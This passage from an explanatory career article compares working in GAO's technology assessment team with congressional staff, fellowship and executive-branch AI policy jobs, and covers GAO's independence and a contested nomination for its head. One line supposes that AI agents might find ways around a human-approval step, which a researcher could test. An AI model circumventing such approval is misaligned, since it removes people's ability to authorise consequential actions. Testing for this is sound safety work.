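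In 2026, the STAA jobs GAO advertised to outsiders seem to have been mainly summer internships, while the Innovation Lab's cloud job was for existing staff. Other parts of GAO also restricted some openings. GAO's *Management and Program Analyst* (2026), a June vacancy in its finance and operations office, was open only to people with federal employment status. GAO's *Deputy Inspector General*, open in November, was for current and former federal employees.

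According to Will's report on GAO's new strategic plan, the agency intends to hire AI experts in the coming years. Many people on GAO's IT and cybersecurity team have retired, and Brown told House appropriators in March 2026 that the team had been "particularly hard hit." GAO may want to rebuild it when it has the money. For now, a student can prepare for the internship announcements early in 2027, and a working engineer can set up a USAJOBS alert while applying elsewhere.

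## Influence and independence compared with congressional staff and executive-branch jobs

The case for working at STAA is that Congress lacks technical knowledge, that both parties will listen to a neutral source, and that what they hear changes their decisions. The first two claims are fairly well supported. The third has good evidence behind it in federal spending, but very little so far in AI.

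### Whether Congress needs the help

Few members of Congress have a background in science or engineering, and an aide in a member's office usually covers several subjects. GAO runs weekly sessions for congressional staff on science and technology or appropriations law. Brown told appropriators that GAO had also hosted 14 events in the past year, on topics including quantum technology and data privacy in AI.

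Congress can also learn about AI from companies, universities and think tanks, which all offer briefings, and an aide can ask a chatbot. But companies have a stake in the answer, and outsiders can't go into an agency and read its files. GAO's advantage is therefore greatest on questions about what the government is doing with AI. It is much smaller on questions about what frontier models can do, because GAO depends on what the companies choose to disclose.

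A senator can understand an AI bill and still oppose it because it would hurt companies in their state, so ignorance may not be the main obstacle to AI legislation. A STAA analyst can't do much about that kind of opposition, while a committee aide can look for a compromise.

### Whether both parties listen

In fiscal 2025 GAO worked for 90 percent of the full committees of Congress and testified 46 times, before 31 committees and subcommittees. Members and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings. STAA accounts for a small part of this activity. It testified 10 times between 2019 and mid-2022, about three times a year, and supported 25 other GAO testimonies, according to GAO's 2022 account of the team.

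Members of Congress often quote whatever supports a view they already hold, so a citation doesn't mean that GAO changed anyone's mind. Technology assessments are especially easy to quote selectively because they give the benefits and drawbacks of every option.

Auditors are in a stronger position because they tell agencies what to do and committees of both parties keep asking for more audits. They can be this direct because they usually measure an agency against an existing law, policy or standard. Many questions about advanced AI, such as when a model is too dangerous to release, have no agreed standard, so STAA would find it hard to recommend an answer without seeming to take sides.

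### Whether decisions change

A law about payments to dead people is one of GAO's clearest successes. GAO recommended that Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury. In December 2020, Congress allowed this for three years. The Treasury found that the records helped it identify, prevent or recover $109 million in payment errors in 2024, the first year of sharing. Congress later made the sharing permanent.

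GAO traces more than 30 provisions of the fiscal 2026 spending bills to its work, and a similar number across two other major laws. GAO reported this count to the senators who decide its budget, and the count doesn't show that Congress would have acted differently without GAO. One provision limits the taxes states can use to pay their share of Medicaid, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to save $191 billion over ten years. Lawmakers had their own reasons to look for savings on that scale, so GAO probably gave them evidence and details for something they already wanted to do.

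None of the provisions Brown described is about AI. The closest are a requirement for better cybersecurity in the Defense Department's background-investigation systems and an extension for a data-analytics center that looks for fraud. The financial benefits GAO reports also come mostly from other fields. About three quarters of the $62.7 billion it reported for fiscal 2025 came from public insurance and benefits, such as health care, and from public safety and security, such as defense.

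There is little evidence on how often agencies act on STAA's own recommendations. Agencies had implemented 36 of 147 by 2022, but that count is more than four years old and does not separate AI from other subjects. DHS agreed with the recommendations in the audit of its AI work, but all of them were still open two years later.

GAO has no such count for policy options, because no particular official has to respond to them and there is nothing to track. If Congress passed a law resembling one of the 16 options in *AI and Cybersecurity*, it would be hard to tell whether the idea came from GAO, the outside experts it consulted, or a lobbyist who had proposed it years earlier. STAA's assessments and confidential advice may therefore have more influence than anyone can show, but someone who needs to see the results of their work would probably be happier doing audits.

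### The Defense Department report

GAO's October 2026 report on responsible AI in the Defense Department is a hard test of GAO's influence, because the department's priorities changed while GAO was working on the subject. The Senate committee requested the work in 2024. In August 2025 the department made its chief digital and AI officer report to the official in charge of research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. In January 2026 it adopted a strategy that stresses speed. Under that strategy, responsible AI includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

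Department officials counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The department's 2022 plan for responsible AI set out 64 lines of effort and left much of the work to the military services and other components.

GAO made its case in terms the department could accept. It argued that responsible development would let troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence, and it made two modest recommendations to the department, on the coordinating forum and on staffing. An analyst who thinks the new strategy is reckless could not say so in a report like this, but could show where the department falls short of its stated goals.

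GAO also asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests the department has not done so. Congress could include this directive in an annual defense bill, which would be a clear example of an AI law that traces to GAO. The report is less than two months old, so it is too early to judge. Even if Congress acts, STAA may not deserve the credit, because GAO's separate defense team normally audits the department.

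### How the jobs compare

Congressional aides are closer to decisions than anyone at STAA. An aide in a member's personal office advises on votes and drafts bills and amendments. Committee aides usually have more influence on a given subject, because they specialize, plan the hearings and negotiate the text the committee votes on.

Technology fellowships are the most natural way into these offices for an engineer without political experience. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a similar program for scientists. The sponsor normally pays the fellow, so the office gets a specialist without spending its own budget. Fellows typically stay for about a year, and some then get a permanent job as congressional staff.

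In the executive branch, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers more technical work. Its staff test AI models and develop voluntary guidance. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is closer to the president but does little technical work. Its staff help write national strategies and coordinate agencies, and many are political appointees or on loan from elsewhere in government.

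| Job | Role in decisions | What they can argue for | Pay | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAA analyst | Informs Congress and recommends changes to agencies | Findings and recommendations that the evidence supports | $72,248–$197,200 in Washington | Permanent posts, but GAO is shrinking |
| Personal-office aide | Advises one member | The member's position | Set by the member; often low for junior aides | Depends on the member staying in office |
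| Committee aide | Drafts and negotiates bills | The chair's or ranking member's position | Usually better than in a personal office | Depends heavily on which party has the majority |
| Technology fellow | Same as the host office | The host's position | Stipend, normally from the sponsor | About a year |
| CAISI technical staff | Test models and write guidance | Technical conclusions, within administration policy | Federal civil-service pay | Varies by appointment; priorities change with the administration |
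| White House science staff | Help draft the president's policy | The administration's position | Federal pay, or salary from a home agency | Appointees usually leave with the president |

None of these jobs lets someone campaign in public for their own views on AI. A congressional aide can argue hard for a bill, but only if their boss supports it, and may have to argue against one they like. STAA analysts avoid that problem, but they never get to argue for a bill. People who mainly want to advocate would do better at a think tank or campaign group.

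Timing currently favors congressional jobs because Democrats take over the committees in January 2027 and their committee offices will probably need more staff, though Republican offices will have to cut staff. Congressional offices can also hire within weeks, while GAO typically takes three to four months. But congressional offices often hire people who share the member's politics, which can make it harder to work for the other party later.

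Experience at STAA is easier to use in a later job with either party. An analyst leaves with published reports to their name and a good understanding of how agencies work, which is useful preparation for a job on a committee or in an agency's AI office. Committee aides leave with better political contacts. CAISI is the best of these options for keeping up technical skills, and therefore for returning to an AI company or research institute.

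### What each could do about human authorization

*AI and Cybersecurity* lists, as one option, requiring human authorization before an AI tool takes a consequential action, such as shutting down part of a network. The drawback is that an automated attack may succeed before anyone approves the response. Someone who wanted to turn this option into a rule would have quite different powers at GAO, on a congressional staff, and in an executive-branch job.

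A STAA analyst can explain the tradeoff and describe how organizations might handle it. If a committee asks for comments on a draft bill, the analyst can point out that "consequential" is too vague, or that people who approve hundreds of requests a day will stop reading them. The analyst can't urge Congress to adopt such a rule, but once an agency has one, GAO's auditors can check whether staff follow it.

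**A personal-office aide** can persuade their member to introduce the requirement as a bill. Most bills never become law, so the aide would probably try to attach the requirement to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. **A committee aide** working on that bill could write the requirement into the first draft, defend it in negotiations and add a mandate for GAO to check the results. **A fellow** could do the same work as their host office's other staff, but might leave before the bill passes.

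**A CAISI researcher** could test whether AI agents find ways around an approval step and help write guidance on designing one that works. Companies could ignore the guidance, but agencies and lawmakers often borrow from NIST's guidance when they need a technical standard. **A White House science adviser** could try to get the requirement into an executive order or national strategy. It could then reach every civilian agency much faster than a law would. However, the White House budget office would probably write the detailed instructions, and a later president could revoke them.

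The committee aide probably has the best chance of creating a lasting rule, and the CAISI researcher the best chance of making it technically sound. The STAA analyst contributes most by explaining the decision before it is made and by finding out, years later, whether the rule worked.

### What protects GAO's neutrality

The president can't fire the Comptroller General, whose term is longer than any president's time in office. Most of GAO's work comes from Congress, and mandates in particular need support from both parties, so GAO addresses the resulting reports to both the chair and the ranking member of a committee. GAO's evidence rules and internal reviews also make it hard for one analyst or manager to slant a report.

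The process for selecting GAO's head is also meant to protect its independence. Under a 1980 law, a vacancy creates a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties and both houses, which must recommend at least three people to the president. In 1981 the commission voted to recommend eight candidates, and President Reagan chose one of them, Charles Bowsher. The commission split along party lines after Bowsher's term ended in 1996, but President Clinton picked David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and his own. It split again in 2010 after interviewing some 20 candidates, according to *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026). Gene Dodaro, who had been acting head since 2008, got the job and served until December 2025.

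GAO's main conflict with the Trump administration is over money. It has repeatedly found that the administration broke a 1974 law by withholding funds that Congress had approved. In September 2026 it ruled that President Trump's cancellation of $810 million in spending was illegal. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, responded that GAO had become "hyper partisan", and the administration says GAO has no authority over the executive branch. The dispute could affect STAA's audits even though it is not about AI, because those audits rely on agencies to provide documents and make officials available.

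### The Ueland nomination

On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies, as Comptroller General. Ueland knows Congress well, having been chief of staff to a Senate majority leader and later Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). But he would come to GAO directly from the White House budget office, which GAO regularly investigates.

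Critics object first to how the White House chose Eric Ueland to head GAO. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found no sign that the commission had ever met. According to its *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), the commission's members had less than 24 hours, on a federal holiday, to suggest names. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that each party had simply sent its own list last time. He is right about the lists, but they came after the commission had worked for more than a year. The White House also had little need to hurry, since the two previous vacancies each lasted more than two years.

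The second objection is that Ueland would be judging the legality of decisions made by an office he helped run. The Comptroller General can also sue the executive branch to release money Congress has approved, so Ueland would have to decide whether to sue his former colleagues. At his hearing on November 19, he admitted he had not read GAO's rulings on withheld funds, which the committee's top Democrat had sent him in advance. He said he did not want to "prejudge" them and had not been involved in many of the cases.

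Ueland told senators that he was "not here as a plant" and had barely discussed the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*). His assurances won over John Curtis, a Republican senator who had called him a partisan pick. Thom Tillis, another Republican, was not convinced and said he could not imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from the people who put him there (quoted in Talking Points Memo, 2026, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*). Ueland may well mean what he promised, but senators would have little way to enforce it, because Congress can remove a Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

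A partisan Comptroller General would probably affect STAA gradually. Committees would still request most of its work, and Democratic chairs could keep asking for studies of AI. But the Comptroller General influences who runs each team, how many staff it gets and which self-initiated projects go ahead. The larger risk is that Democrats would stop trusting GAO, and even an analyst's careful reports would lose much of their value.

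The committee approved Ueland on December 1 by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Tillis has kept him out of the group of nominees that the Senate plans to confirm together, so Republicans would have to use some of their few remaining days for a separate vote. They had not held that vote by December 4, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January, the nomination lapses, and Trump would have to resubmit it to a Senate run by Democrats. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will take over Paul's committee, plans to look for a candidate both parties can support.
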